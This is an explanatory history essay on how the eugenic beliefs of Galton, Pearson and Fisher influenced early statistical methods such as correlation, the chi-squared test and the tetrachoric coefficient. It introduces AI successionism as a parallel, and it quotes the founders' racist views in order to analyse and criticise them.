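# How founders' beliefs about the future shaped technical fields: eugenics in statistics and successionism in AI

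## What does it mean for a founder's beliefs to shape a field?

Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher did much of the work of founding modern statistics, which took shape in Britain between the 1880s and the 1930s. Galton introduced correlation, a measure of how closely two quantities vary together. Pearson devised the chi-squared test, which measures how far a set of counts departs from what a theory predicts. Fisher developed analysis of variance, which splits the variation in a set of measurements into parts attributed to different causes. Medical researchers, agronomists and psychologists still rely on these tools. All three men also campaigned for eugenics, the programme of improving the human population by influencing who has children. Galton coined the term in 1883 and left money for a chair in eugenics at University College London (UCL), which Pearson held first and Fisher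 after him.

Historians have argued since the 1970s about how much the eugenics campaign had to do with the science of statistics. Aubrey Clayton, a mathematician, argued in Nautilus' *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics* (2020) that statistical and eugenic thinking are "deeply intertwined" and that the original purpose survives in methods students still learn. Magnello rejects the premise in *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics*, writing that scholars have falsely assumed that eugenics gave Pearson his reason for creating new methods. The disagreement is partly about what the archives hold and partly about what "shape" means. A belief can lead someone to enter a field without affecting his work there, and it can also determine what the field's textbooks contain.

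A similar question arises in artificial intelligence, where some leading figures are successionists. They believe that AI may rightly replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, or that people should welcome or help that change. The founders of statistics also had firm ideas about what humanity should become, and there is now a century of evidence about their field.

In this report, a founder is anyone whose early work, money or organising set a field's first problems, methods or institutions. An ideology about the future is a set of beliefs about where humanity is heading and where it should head, held firmly enough to guide action.

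### Three founders and the futures they wanted

Galton (1822–1911) was a scientist of independent means and a half-cousin of Charles Darwin. He had the aim of eugenics long before he coined the word. In his 1865 magazine essay, *Hereditary Talent and Character*, he observed that breeders could mould the bodies of animals almost like clay, and he set out to show that "mental qualities are equally under control". Four years later, in *Hereditary Genius*, he counted how many eminent men had eminent relatives and took the result as a measure of how strongly ability runs in families. In one chapter he ranked the races by intellect and placed Africans well below Europeans. This outlook is called hereditarian because it holds that differences between people, especially mental ones, are mostly inherited. Galton's counts could not establish this, since eminent families also pass on money, schooling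 and introductions.

With correlation and the related technique of regression, Galton could measure how well one quantity predicts another, such as a father's height and a son's. Pearson later established the usual formula for correlation. It converts each measurement to the number of standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) it lies above or below its average, multiplies each person's two figures together, and averages the products over everyone. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means the quantities have no straight-line relation.

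Galton introduced the word "eugenics" in 1883, in *Inquiries into human faculty and its development*. He wanted "a brief word to express the science of improving stock", and he meant it to cover not just the choice of marriage partners but every influence, however remote, that gave the "more suitable races or strains of blood" a better chance of prevailing quickly over the less suitable. Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, quote the passage and stress that this original meaning had nothing to do with the later policies of the Nazis. That is fair as to policy, but the definition still contains a ranking, since nobody can apply it without first deciding which strains are more suitable.

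Late in life Galton gave a lecture called "Probability, the Foundation of Eugenics", which appears in his *Essays in eugenics*. He regretted that people still married almost anybody. He expected that once researchers had gathered enough evidence, the time would come for a "Holy War against customs and prejudices" that he thought damaged the race.

Pearson (1857–1936) came to statistics less directly. He placed third in Cambridge's mathematics examination in 1879, studied physics, philosophy and law in Germany, qualified as a barrister, which he hated, wrote a romantic novel, and lectured on Karl Marx at revolutionary clubs in Soho. In 1884 he became professor of applied mathematics at UCL, where he worked on the theory of elastic materials. He turned to statistics in 1892, when the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon asked for help with his measurements of crabs from Naples. The distribution of one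 set of measurements had two humps instead of the single hump of the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. According to Magnello, the system of curves that Pearson developed in response was the start of modern mathematical statistics, and the chi-squared test of 1900 grew from the same line of work.

To carry out the test, a statistician takes the difference between the observed count and the count the theory predicts for each category, squares it, divides it by the predicted count, and adds up the results. If a coin gives 540 heads and 460 tails in 1,000 tosses, where a fair coin should give about 500 of each, the sum is 40²/500 + 40²/500, or 6.4. A fair coin produces a sum at least that large in only a little over 1 per cent of such runs, so there is reason to doubt that the coin is fair.

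Pearson also built the subject's institutions. He founded the journal *Biometrika* with Weldon and Galton, named for biometry, the statistical study of variation and inheritance in living things. In 1917 he set up the first degree course in mathematical statistics. He had held the Galton chair of eugenics since 1911.

Pearson's hopes for the future were national. In an address at Newcastle in November 1900, during the Boer War, he described the nation as an organised whole "substantially recruited from the better stocks", which kept its edge abroad "chiefly by way of war with inferior races". Clayton quotes both phrases in Nautilus. Pearson's socialism was part of this view. He objected to inherited wealth because it put stupid men in charge, and to wide class differences because they weakened the nation's sense of common interest, but he opposed state aid generous enough to let the weaker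 stocks multiply as fast as the better ones. He reissued the address in 1919 among his eugenics laboratory's published lectures, according to the Legacies of Eugenics project's *Pearson (1919) National Life from the Standpoint of Science*.

Fisher's (1890–1962) interest in eugenics came before his work in statistics. He began studying mathematics at Cambridge in 1909 and helped found the university's eugenics society in 1911. On 10 November that year, aged twenty-one, he read the society a paper on heredity. Two schools of research were then at odds, the biometricians and the followers of Mendelism, the study of inheritance through discrete factors, later called genes. Fisher told his fellow students that he had devoted himself almost wholly to both, as "the two lines of modern research which are of particular interest in Eugenics". ProSocial World's *Science, Racism, and Remembrance* (2021)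 quotes a passage in which he pointed out that only ten generations separated Shakespeare from Darwin. He conceded that combining the qualities of such men in a race that reliably passed them on might seem an overwhelming task, but he said that "such a race will inevitably arise" in whichever country first worked out how mental traits are inherited. He wanted able men to come from any class, and to see that "their birth-rate is higher than that of the general population".

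Two years later, in *Some Hopes of a Eugenist*, Fisher (1914) went further. He borrowed from Nietzsche's Zarathustra the thought that, as the ape is to man, "so shall man be to Beyond Man, a joke, and a sore shame". He thought Darwinism had shown both the ideal and the method: "the best are to become better by survival". He told his audience that eugenists were, perhaps without knowing it, "the agents of a new phase of evolution", because they would marry better than other people and have more children. The paper combines prediction with duty. Fisher expected the nations that practised eugenics to supplant the others, and he urged his listeners to give up social success for the sake of eugenics.

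Fisher worked at an investment company and taught school before joining the agricultural research station at Rothamsted in 1919. There he developed the analysis of variance and other methods, for which many consider him the leading statistician of the century. In an analysis of variance, an experimenter who tries four manures on twenty plots of wheat compares how much the average yield varies between manures with how much the yield varies among plots that received the same manure. If the variation between manures is much larger, the manures probably differ in their effect. Fisher took over Pearson's eugenics chair in 1933 and later moved to the chair of genetics at Cambridge. Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* that he remained a eugenicist until his death.

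Support for eugenics could mean very different things in practice. Some measures aimed to raise the birth rate among people whom eugenists favoured. Fisher campaigned for family allowances that would leave parents, on average, as well off as childless people of the same standing, so that a large family would no longer be a handicap to the professional classes. He also objected to taxing a husband and wife on their joint income, because it penalised marriage. Other measures aimed to stop births among people whom eugenists thought unfit, by confining them in institutions or sterilising them. Bodmer and colleagues note that this is usually called negative eugenics. Fisher backed voluntary sterilisation of the "feeble-minded", a label of the period for people with intellectual disabilities. Galton had wanted the state to encourage marriages among the elite and discourage them among paupers, habitual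 criminals and the insane.

Tax rebates to encourage births and sterilisation to prevent them affect people very differently, so a person could support one and oppose the other. In 1924 the left-wing geneticist J. B. S. Haldane thought the Eugenics Education Society, the movement's main body in Britain, had done good work in persuading intelligent people to have more children. In the same essay, he attacked its members for opposing help to the children of the poor. Both kinds of measure rest on the hereditarian premise and on somebody's ranking of human worth, so an argument against the premise applies to both. But a scientist's support for family allowances is only weak evidence of his views on sterilisation.

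### Five ways a belief can act on a field

The mildest way a belief about the future can influence a field is by motivating someone to take up the subject and persist through its drudgery, while the subject itself turns out much as anyone else would have made it. Evidence of such a motive should come from letters and talks that predate the work rather than from memoirs, because people reinterpret their pasts. Magnello found that Pearson reacted cautiously to Galton's book *Natural Inheritance* when he read it in 1889, and gave it a large part in his own development only in 1934, near the end of his life. The evidence for Fisher is stronger, because his 1911 talk to a eugenics society already sketched the reconciliation of Mendelism and biometry that he published in 1918. But the 1918 paper does not mention eugenics, as Bodmer and colleagues point out.

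A founder's beliefs can also influence which problems a field works on. In a 1909 lecture, Pearson insisted that nobody should attempt practical eugenics before measuring the relative weight of heredity and environment, according to the summary in the Legacies of Eugenics project's *Pearson (1909) The Groundwork of Eugenics*. A research agenda follows from that demand. To show this kind of influence, a historian needs to know which questions the founder worked on and which he left alone, and whether the belief explains the pattern better than anything else does. Bernard Norton and Donald MacKenzie, who reopened the subject in the 1970s, made such an argument about Fisher's 1930 book on natural selection. The book dwells on fitness and progress and has little on how new species form, and they thought this was what one would expect from someone who came to evolution through an interest in improving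 human beings. Rival explanations need the same scrutiny. Pearson also got problems from Weldon's work on crabs, which had nothing to do with human breeding, and Bodmer and colleagues, trustees of the Fisher Memorial Trust, trace much of Fisher's inspiration to farm experiments.

It is much harder to show that a belief has entered the content of a method. The historian would have to find an assumption, a definition or a default in the mathematics that someone with other beliefs would have chosen differently, and then show that the choice alters the answers. Pearson's quarrel with his former student George Udny Yule over how to measure association is the obvious place to look. In Nautilus, Clayton makes a broader claim about significance tests, the family of procedures that includes chi-squared. Researchers use these tests to judge whether a difference exists, not how large it is or what caused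 it, and he thinks this suited men who wanted to prove that separate racial groups existed. He adds that Pearson used the word "homogeneous" both of data and of the nation he hoped for. This is weak evidence, since "homogeneous" was ordinary mathematical vocabulary. The point about existence and size is stronger, but it shows only that the method suited eugenists, not that anyone designed it for them, and by Clayton's own account Weldon's crabs prompted the chi-squared test.

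Money and posts are easier to trace. During the First World War Leonard Darwin, a son of Charles and president of the Eugenics Education Society, found £100 a year plus train fares for Fisher, then a schoolteacher with no scientific post, in return for about a quarter of his working time. Aylward and colleagues report that Fisher taught himself much of his genetics in the society's library and wrote his famous 1918 paper in its offices. Account books and terms of appointment can establish such facts, but whether the money changed the work or merely let it continue depends on what the recipient would have done without it. Pearson kept separate rooms, accounts and journals for his biometric and eugenics laboratories, and Magnello argues from this that the eugenics laboratory did not govern the biometric one. The separate accounts do limit what one can infer from the funding, but they show less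 about Pearson himself, who directed both laboratories.

The last kind of influence concerns public standing, and it can run in either direction. The Eugenics Society handed out thousands of copies of a paper by Fisher in its campaign for sterilisation, and his reputation in statistics lent weight to the cause. In 2020, because of the founders' ties to eugenics, UCL took the names of Galton and Pearson off its buildings, and the American and Canadian societies that ran the Fisher lecture renamed it. These decisions show how institutions judged their own past, but not whether the public trusts a clinical trial any less because Fisher devised the analysis. Testing that would require surveys that compare people who know the history with people who do not, or that question the same people before and after they learn it.

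### Comparing founders with their colleagues

A founder may have done certain work because of a belief, in spite of it, or for unrelated reasons. Historians cannot rerun the past without the belief, so the best they can do is compare the founder with colleagues who did similar work at about the same time but did not share the belief. If those colleagues reached the same method, the belief was not necessary to it. The case for influence becomes strong when they chose other problems or assumptions and nothing else explains the difference.

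Some comparisons of this kind already exist. Magnello names several people who tried to devise a test of fit before Pearson, among them the German Wilhelm Lexis, Francis Edgeworth in 1887, the American Erasmus de Forest and the Italian Luigi Perozzo. Their formulas lacked the theoretical basis that Pearson supplied. Still, the number of attempts suggests that mathematicians would have worked on the problem whatever Pearson thought about breeding. Similarly, Haldane and the American Sewall Wright built the mathematical theory of evolution alongside Fisher.

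Few scientists of the period held no eugenic beliefs, so most of the available comparisons are between different kinds and strengths of eugenic belief. Haldane sat on the founding council of Oxford's student eugenics society, and the economist John Maynard Keynes and the biologist Julian Huxley were members of the national one. William Bateson, who gave genetics its name, thought the national society's aims noble but refused to join because he feared that an alliance with an applied cause might absorb a young science. Lionel Penrose, the physician who followed Fisher in the Galton chair in 1945, is an unusually valuable comparison because he rejected selective breeding outright, although he entered genetics later and from psychiatry.

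Education also makes it harder to tell whether a founder's politics shaped his science. At Cambridge, Fisher read Bateson, whose school treated heredity as close to destiny. At Oxford, Haldane attended lectures in the tradition of Weldon, which taught that heredity and environment together produce every visible trait. Aylward and colleagues think these early lessons had a lasting effect on how each man judged eugenics. The two men's later disagreement about heredity may therefore have come from their politics or from what they were taught.

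Comparing colleagues cannot reveal the influence of a belief they share. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, whom Bodmer and colleagues quote, worried that historians who concentrate on the creators of ideas forget to ask what social circumstances raised the problem. If nearly everyone in a field takes it for granted that people can be ranked by inherited worth, that belief may steer all of them. Comparisons between countries or generations are better for detecting this kind of influence.

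### The genetic fallacy

Even if the evidence showed that eugenics influenced every part of the development of statistics, that would not prove the methods wrong. Judging whether a claim or method is correct by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy ("genetic" here refers to origin, not genes). The arithmetic of the coin example depends on a few assumptions, chiefly that the tosses do not influence one another and that there are enough of them. Anyone can check the result by proof or by tossing coins, and it does not depend on what they think of Pearson's beliefs.

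Penrose is the best historical example. Fisher had shown in 1918 how to divide the variation in a trait among its causes, and he used this method to argue that environment mattered little, which he regarded as good news for eugenics. Decades later, Penrose applied the same method to intellectual disability and reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that the resemblance between relatives was weaker evidence for heredity than people had supposed, partly because siblings share a home as well as genes. He also argued that a slight improvement in the environment in one generation could "easily swamp" any effect of the differences in birth rate that alarmed eugenists. Aylward and colleagues note the irony that tools Fisher had designed to support eugenics now helped undermine it.

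The statisticians Joe Guinness, Harry Crane and Ryan Martin argued similarly in the dispute over the Fisher lecture that people can celebrate and use a scientific contribution while disagreeing wholeheartedly with its author's beliefs. Clayton, who quotes them in Nautilus, doubts that science and scientist can be separated so easily. He may be right about the history, but his best objection to significance testing would be just as serious if Fisher and the method's other inventors had been blameless. In 1968 the psychologists David Lykken and Paul Meehl analysed 57,000 questionnaires from Minnesota high-school students and found a statistically significant association in all 105 pairs of variables they examined, including birth order and religious views. With enough data almost every association becomes significant, so significance is a poor guide to which ones matter.

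A claim's origins still have some bearing on whether to believe it, especially when readers have to take it on trust. Readers can check a theorem themselves, but few can repeat a survey of thousands of families. If the person who ran the survey strongly wanted one answer, readers have good reason to re-examine how he collected the data. The American psychologist Henry Goddard published family trees that seemed to show feeble-mindedness passing down the generations as a simple Mendelian trait. Later scholars found confirmation bias, embellishment and fabrication in his research. In 1924 Fisher used Goddard's figures to calculate how fast sterilisation or segregation could reduce "mental defect", and his mathematical skill could not correct the faults in those figures.

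## Did eugenics shape the statistics of Galton and Pearson?

Galton needed a measure of inheritance before he could say what selective breeding would achieve. A few generations of chosen marriages could change a population if exceptional parents had children who were nearly as exceptional, but the gain would be small if the children fell most of the way back to the average. His attempts to find out which was true led him to regression and correlation.

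### From sweet peas to correlation

Galton had few measurements of human families in the 1870s, so he began with sweet peas. In 1875 he sorted seeds into seven sizes and gave packets to friends, who grew the plants and sent back the new seeds. The offspring of large seeds were larger than average, but only by about a third as much as their parents. The offspring of small seeds were also closer to average than their parents.

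In the 1880s Galton offered prizes for family records and obtained the heights of 928 adult children of 205 couples. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to put them on the men's scale and averaged each father and mother into a single "mid-parent". He then made a table with mid-parents' heights down the side and children's heights along the top, and counted the children in each cell. He found that mid-parents three inches above the average had children who were, on average, about two inches above it. He called this regression towards mediocrity, meaning the average. The proportion, two-thirds, is a regression coefficient.

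Galton could also read the table down its columns, from children to parents. Children three inches above the average had mid-parents only about one inch above it. A child's height cannot affect its parents' heights, so regression need not be a special force of heredity. It appears whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated, although Galton went on to explain it partly by the influence of more distant ancestors.

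The two proportions differ because averaging two parents evens out their extremes, so the spread of mid-parents' heights is only about 0.71 of the spread of children's. Measuring each group in units of its own spread removes the difference. Predicting child from mid-parent then gives ⅔ × 0.71, and predicting mid-parent from child gives ⅓ ÷ 0.71, both of which come to 0.47. In 1888, while comparing people's heights with the lengths of their forearms, Galton saw the general principle that one number could describe how closely two quantities went together, whichever he started from and whatever units he used. He called it "co-relation".

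Astronomers had long used the same bell-shaped curve for a different purpose. They measured a star's position many times, took the average as the best estimate, and wanted the scatter around it to be as small as possible. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet extended this thinking to people, treating the average man as the ideal and everyone else as a departure from it. Galton wrote that the errors the astronomers hoped to remove "were the very things I wanted to preserve and to know about". In *Hereditary Genius*, a book review with the same title as Galton's book, the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards ranks this among Galton's most profound observations.

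The change of purpose affected the mathematics. In 1846 the French physicist Auguste Bravais wrote down the equation for two errors that depend on each other. He was trying to locate a point in space, so he had no reason to turn the dependence itself into a measure. Galton did, because he hoped to breed from exceptional people and needed to know how far their departures from the average would persist in their descendants.

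Eugenics therefore had a good deal to do with Galton's choice of problem, but its influence is harder to find in the statistics he produced. Darwin had also treated variation as the raw material of evolution, and Weldon took up Galton's methods in 1889 to study marine animals. Nothing in the formula for correlation refers to heredity, and it applies equally well to forearm measurements and to family resemblance. Galton's doubtful assumption, that all biological measurements followed the bell curve, came from astronomers. Magnello describes a device he made to stretch or squeeze a figure until it fit the curve. Pearson spent much of the 1890s attacking this assumption, but he relied on it himself when he turned to traits that nobody could measure on a scale.

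### Three measures of one epidemic

Correlation in Galton's sense requires measurements, but many observations come only as categories. A patient lives or dies, and a clerk records him as vaccinated or not. In 1900 Pearson and Yule each published a way to measure association in such a table. Twelve years later Yule (1912), in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, compared the possible measures and attacked Pearson's. He began with the Sheffield smallpox epidemic of 1887–88:

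| | Recovered | Died | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 3,951 | 200 | 4,151 |
| Unvaccinated | 278 | 274 | 552 |
| Total | 4,229 | 474 | 4,703 |

About 95 per cent of the vaccinated patients recovered, against 50 per cent of the unvaccinated. If the four inner cells are labelled a, b, c and d, reading across the top row and then the bottom, ad is 3,951 × 274 = 1,082,574 and bc is 200 × 278 = 55,600. The two products would be equal if recovery were unrelated to vaccination.

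Yule's own coefficient, which he called Q after Quetelet, divides the difference between the products by their sum:

Q = (ad − bc)/(ad + bc) = 1,026,974/1,138,174 = 0.90

The phi coefficient has the same numerator, but its denominator is the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

phi = 1,026,974/√(4,151 × 552 × 4,229 × 474) = 0.48

Pearson's measure, now called the tetrachoric correlation, takes more work to calculate. It assumes that a hidden continuous scale underlies each pair of categories, such as resistance to smallpox, and that people follow a bell curve on it. Since 10.1 per cent of the patients died, the statistician cuts the resistance curve at the point that leaves that share below it. He cuts a second curve, for degree of vaccination, so that the 11.7 per cent who were unvaccinated lie below. If the two scales were unrelated, about 1.2 per cent of patients would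 fall below both cuts. In Sheffield 5.8 per cent did, the 274 who were unvaccinated and died. The statistician then looks for the correlation between the hidden scales that would produce this share, and gets about 0.77.

The same 4,703 patients thus yield 0.90, 0.48 and 0.77. All the arithmetic is correct, but the coefficients answer different questions.

Q depends only on the odds of recovery, which were nearly 20 to 1 among the vaccinated and about even among the unvaccinated. Calculating it requires no assumptions about hidden scales. Q equals 1 whenever b or c is zero, so if no vaccinated patient had died, it would be 1 even though about half the unvaccinated recovered.

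Phi is the ordinary correlation that results from scoring vaccination and recovery as 1 and their absence as 0. It uses the categories as recorded and assumes no hidden scales beneath them. It can reach 1 only if every vaccinated patient recovers and every unvaccinated one dies. Sheffield had 552 unvaccinated patients and 474 deaths, so with those totals phi could not have exceeded 0.92. The tetrachoric correlation estimates the correlation between two hidden scales, and the estimate is right only if those scales exist and jointly follow the normal distribution.

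The choice of measure matters most when comparing tables. In Leicester, which had a mild epidemic and many unvaccinated patients, Yule found a Q of 0.86 and a phi of 0.23. For two London hospitals, Homerton and Fulham, he found a Q of 0.80 and a phi of 0.41. Vaccination and recovery were thus more closely associated in Leicester than in London by Q, but much less closely by phi. Yule pointed out that the proportion of people vaccinated depended on how vigorously the authorities enforced the law. He wanted a measure that would stay the same if a town vaccinated more people but the death rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated patients did not change. Q has that property, but phi and the tetrachoric correlation do not.

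### The quarrel between Pearson and Yule

Pearson had included a smallpox table among his examples in 1900. He labelled recovery and death "Strength to resist small-pox when incurred", and the presence or absence of a vaccination scar "Degree of effective vaccination". Yule thought it was a mistake to treat these categories as matters of degree. People who had died of smallpox were "all equally dead", he wrote, and nobody was more unvaccinated than anyone else. He argued that the table's four counts could not show whether a hidden scale followed a bell curve, so Pearson had measured at best a "hypothetical correlation between supposititious variables".

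Yule's more damaging argument came from testing traits with several ordered categories. Pearson had sorted eye colour into eight shades, from light blue to black, and reduced each table to two-by-two by dividing the shades into lighter and darker. If the hidden scales were normal, the tetrachoric correlation should be about the same wherever the shades were divided. Yule tried sixteen pairs of divisions in the table for fathers and sons and got correlations from 0.27 to 0.58. Pearson had published 0.55. For pairs of brothers the range was 0.24 to 0.52, and Pearson's figure was again at the top. When Yule kept all eight shades and calculated an ordinary correlation, he got 0.28 for brothers. He concluded that the correlation between parents and children in eye colour was about one-third, whereas Pearson had put it at about one-half. He reached the same conclusion about coat colour in horses.

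The coefficient could also understate a correlation. Yule tried it on the ages of husbands and wives in the 1901 census, where the true correlation was 0.91, and got values from 0.78 to 0.97. With barometer readings at two weather stations, where the true correlation was 0.76, he got values from 0.70 to 0.85. Someone who had only a two-by-two table would not know whether the coefficient was too high or too low.

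Pearson's side had some good replies. At the meeting where Yule read his paper, the medical statistician Major Greenwood pointed out that doctors graded smallpox by its rash, from a few spots to the haemorrhagic form, and that vaccinations differed in how well they took, so a continuous scale of severity was not absurd. Yule answered that it was still an unnecessary hypothesis, and that death depended on the strength of the attack as well as on the patient. Another speaker, E. C. Snow, had used a table of the heights of fathers and sons, which are close to normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.52. He cut the table in six different places and got tetrachoric values between 0.52 and 0.59, while Q lay between 0.64 and 0.71. When Pearson's assumption held, his coefficient came much closer to the true correlation.

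Pearson also thought that Q overstated association. In *On a Novel Method of Regarding the Association of Two Variates* (1912), he invented a table of 1,000 mothers in which 750 worked both before and after giving birth and 250 worked at neither time. Q is 1, the value for a perfect association. But some of the 750 might have moved from factory work to charring or taken work home, and a table with only "employed" and "unemployed" would hide those changes. Pearson preferred another of his measures, the coefficient of contingency, which is 0.71 here and allows for not knowing the finer categories. He conceded that the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes normality, would also be 1, so by 1912 he was not defending it for every purpose.

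The following year, Pearson and his colleague David Heron published a reply of almost 200 pages. *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate* (Ekström, 2011) describes it as scathing. Pearson and Heron warned of "irreparable damage" to statistical theory if Yule's views prevailed. They insisted that vaccination, regarded as conferring immunity, was "an essentially continuous variable", and asked whether Yule looked on death as the addition of one unit to recovery. That last jibe partly applies to phi, which does score the two outcomes as numbers, although any two different numbers would give the same result apart from its sign.

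Ekström considers the dispute unnecessary. He proves that if the row and column totals are fixed, each value of phi corresponds to exactly one value of the tetrachoric correlation. The two always have the same sign and are zero together, so he concludes that the choice between them hardly affects the result of an analysis. This is right for someone who only wants to know whether vaccination and recovery are associated. But it doesn't help someone who compares tables with different totals, as Yule did with Sheffield and Leicester, or someone whose argument depends on whether a correlation is one-half or one-third, as Pearson's argument about heredity did.

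### Why Pearson wanted a correlation

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made this dispute central to *Statistics in Britain* (1981). He argued that "eugenics did not merely motivate their statistical work but affected its content" (quoted by Edwards). The tetrachoric correlation was his best example from Pearson's work.

Eugenists cared most about mental and moral qualities, such as ability and conscientiousness. Nobody could measure these the way they measured height, but a teacher could sort children into the able and the dull. Pearson already had ordinary correlations for height, about one-half between brothers. To show that ability ran in families as strongly as height did, he needed a comparable figure for the sorted children.

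The tetrachoric correlation recovers the correlation between two normal quantities from a two-by-two table, while Q and phi generally do not. If the quantities have a correlation of 0.5 and both are split at their averages, a third of the cases will be above average on both and a third below average on both. Each of the other two cells will hold a sixth. Q is then 0.6 and phi is 0.33, but the tetrachoric correlation is 0.5. According to MacKenzie, Pearson defended the tetrachoric coefficient so fiercely because his eugenic argument required this property. Yule, who wanted to compare the effects of vaccination in different towns, did not need it.

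In his Huxley Lecture of 1903, Pearson compared the inheritance of mental and moral characters with that of physical ones. He found correlations of about one-half for both and inferred that people inherit their minds as they inherit their bodies. If so, better schools could do little for the national stock. Yule objected that Pearson had calculated the figures inconsistently, some from a single division of the table and others from an average of four. For the eye colour of brothers, Pearson had averaged four divisions and reported 0.54, close to the 0.52 he had found in earlier data. Yule thought that the single division used for the earlier data would have given 0.64 for the new data. The averaging therefore lowered the figure, which is evidence against the idea that Pearson simply chose whatever made heredity look strongest. But it also made his results look more consistent than they were.

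MacKenzie can explain why Yule, who had been Pearson's student and knew the mathematics, which he called magnificent, still wanted a different kind of measure. Yule had a different problem. But the property that MacKenzie identified was useful to anyone who studied heredity, eugenist or not. Pearson first applied the coefficient to coat colour in horses as well as eye colour in humans, and later studied greyhounds and cattle. A biologist looking for one law of inheritance for many species would also have wanted to compare colours with heights. The evidence that Pearson's study of heredity shaped the coefficient is therefore strong, but it is less clear that eugenics did, because he was also trying to answer Weldon's questions about evolution.

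Mathematical habit may also explain the assumption of normality. A Mr Sanger, who seconded the vote of thanks to Yule in 1912, said that statisticians had inherited a "passion for the normal curve" from the theory of errors. He admitted that he shared the prejudice, because as a mathematician he liked a formula that led to interesting mathematics. According to Ekström, Pearson and Heron argued that nobody had yet dealt effectively with any other joint distribution of two quantities. Someone with no interest in eugenics might have assumed normality for either reason.

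### Magnello's and Edwards's replies

Edwards's review is hostile to MacKenzie's sociological theory but not to his history. Edwards calls the chapter on the two-by-two table good and says it breaks new ground, but he argues that the sociology adds nothing. He calls it "banal" to say that Galton's eugenics reflected his social position, since everyone's background affects what they think about. He also notes that in Pearson's case MacKenzie himself retreated to saying that beliefs and social interests matched, which is much weaker than saying that one produced the other. Edwards compares predicting a scientist's ideas from his class to predicting the path of one molecule from the behaviour of a gas.

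This is a fair criticism of any claim that professional men in general were bound to produce a certain kind of statistics. But it does not rebut the narrower claim about the tetrachoric correlation, because that claim rests on what Pearson was trying to compare and what his coefficient could do.

Magnello (1999), in *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics*, disputes the historical facts, arguing that Pearson ran his biometric and eugenics laboratories on different methods. When Galton asked him in 1906 to take over the eugenics work, Pearson hesitated, saying he did not want to carry everything into "the biometric vortex". The eugenics staff then relied mainly on family pedigrees, some covering hundreds of relatives, and on actuarial death rates. One early study compared the mortality of tuberculosis patients after treatment with that of the general population. The staff also used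 correlations and other biometric methods, but these were secondary.

Her evidence helps correct the idea that Pearson invented all his statistics for eugenics, but the two were less separate than she suggests. She quotes a 1925 letter in which Pearson promised that his new journal, *Annals of Eugenics*, would "of course, be run on biometric lines". She counts 49 papers by him on eugenics and gives them as 0.09 per cent of his publications. That would mean he published more than 54,000 papers, so she presumably meant 9 per cent. Pearson took charge of the eugenics laboratory in 1907, seven years after he published the tetrachoric correlation, so the laboratory's later routine cannot show why he devised the coefficient.

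MacKenzie's view that Pearson was committed to one kind of measure fits the record of how he chose his coefficients better than Magnello's view that he matched the measure to the data. Magnello writes that he used the tetrachoric correlation when a continuous scale lay behind the categories, and phi when the division was a true one, such as "vaccinated" and "not-vaccinated". But Pearson used the tetrachoric correlation for vaccination in 1900, when it gave 0.6 for a table whose phi is 0.3. He used it again in 1904 for every table in a report on typhoid inoculation in the army, as the epidemiologist Harry Shannon explains in a 2008 note for the James Lind Library. Magnello herself, a few pages after giving that example, lists the tetrachoric among the measures used for vaccination and recovery from smallpox. In 1913 Pearson and Heron insisted that vaccination was continuous.

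The commitment also did harm outside eugenics. In the typhoid report, Pearson measured the benefit of inoculation on a scale that suited comparisons with the inheritance of height, which made a large benefit look modest. In one table, inoculated soldiers had about a seventh of the other soldiers' risk of catching typhoid, and their odds of escaping it were 7.9 times as high. The tetrachoric correlation was only 0.445, which Pearson classed as "moderate". He judged the correlations as a whole too low to prove the inoculation worthwhile and called for a better vaccine.

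### Biased methods and biased use

The tetrachoric correlation has a flaw that can mislead whenever the hidden scales are not normally distributed, whether it is applied to barometer readings or to brothers' traits. A sound method can also lead to a false conclusion if the person using it makes an unfair comparison. Pearson's best-known claims about heredity and race depended mostly on unfair comparisons.

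In April 1910, Pearson gave an address on nature and nurture to the Social and Political Education League. He measured heredity by the correlations between siblings in physical traits such as height, eye colour and head shape, which ranged from 0.43 to 0.65. For environment, he correlated, among other things, a child's weight with its father's wages or its mother's employment, and sharpness of eyesight with the economic condition of the home. These correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.11. He concluded that environment had less than a fifth of the influence of heredity.

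Magnello, who usually defends Pearson, thinks he put too much weight on these numbers. She suggests that the low correlations may have come from how he constructed the variables, the narrow range of his scales or an unrepresentative sample. If nearly all the families in a survey are poor, for example, differences in wages will explain little about the children's weight, however much poverty affects it.

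The comparison was also unequal. Siblings resemble each other because of their shared home as well as their heredity, as Penrose later argued, but Pearson compared this combined effect with single, crude features of the environment, such as whether the mother had a job. His figures for heredity also concerned different traits (eye colour and head shape) from his figures for environment (weight and eyesight). Pearson's choice of coefficient may have made matters worse for eye colour, where Yule's estimate for brothers was about half of his, but even exact correlations would not have justified his figure of one-fifth.

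In 1910 Pearson and his colleague Margaret Moul began a study of Jewish immigrants by examining children at the Jews' Free School in East London, most of them from Russian and Polish families. They began publishing the results in 1925 in the *Annals of Eugenics*, which Pearson edited. They asked whether Britain should restrict immigration by race, and concluded that the Jewish population was on average "somewhat inferior physically and mentally" to the native one. They admitted that some of the children had done brilliantly at school, but argued that no cattle breeder would buy a whole herd in the hope of finding one or two fine specimens in it.

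*Karl Pearson and Eugenics* (Delzell and Poliak, 2012) re-examines the study's design and some of its calculations. Pearson and Moul had taken about 600 children from one school and called them a fair random sample of the population. For Gentile children, they used only figures that other investigators had collected, as much as five to ten years apart. They often left out the sample sizes, so readers could not tell whether a difference was larger than chance would produce. The sample probably included siblings, whom they treated as unrelated. Even a finding in the immigrants' favour, that the Jewish children had healthier neck glands, relied on a Gentile comparison group whose origin Pearson and Moul did not give.

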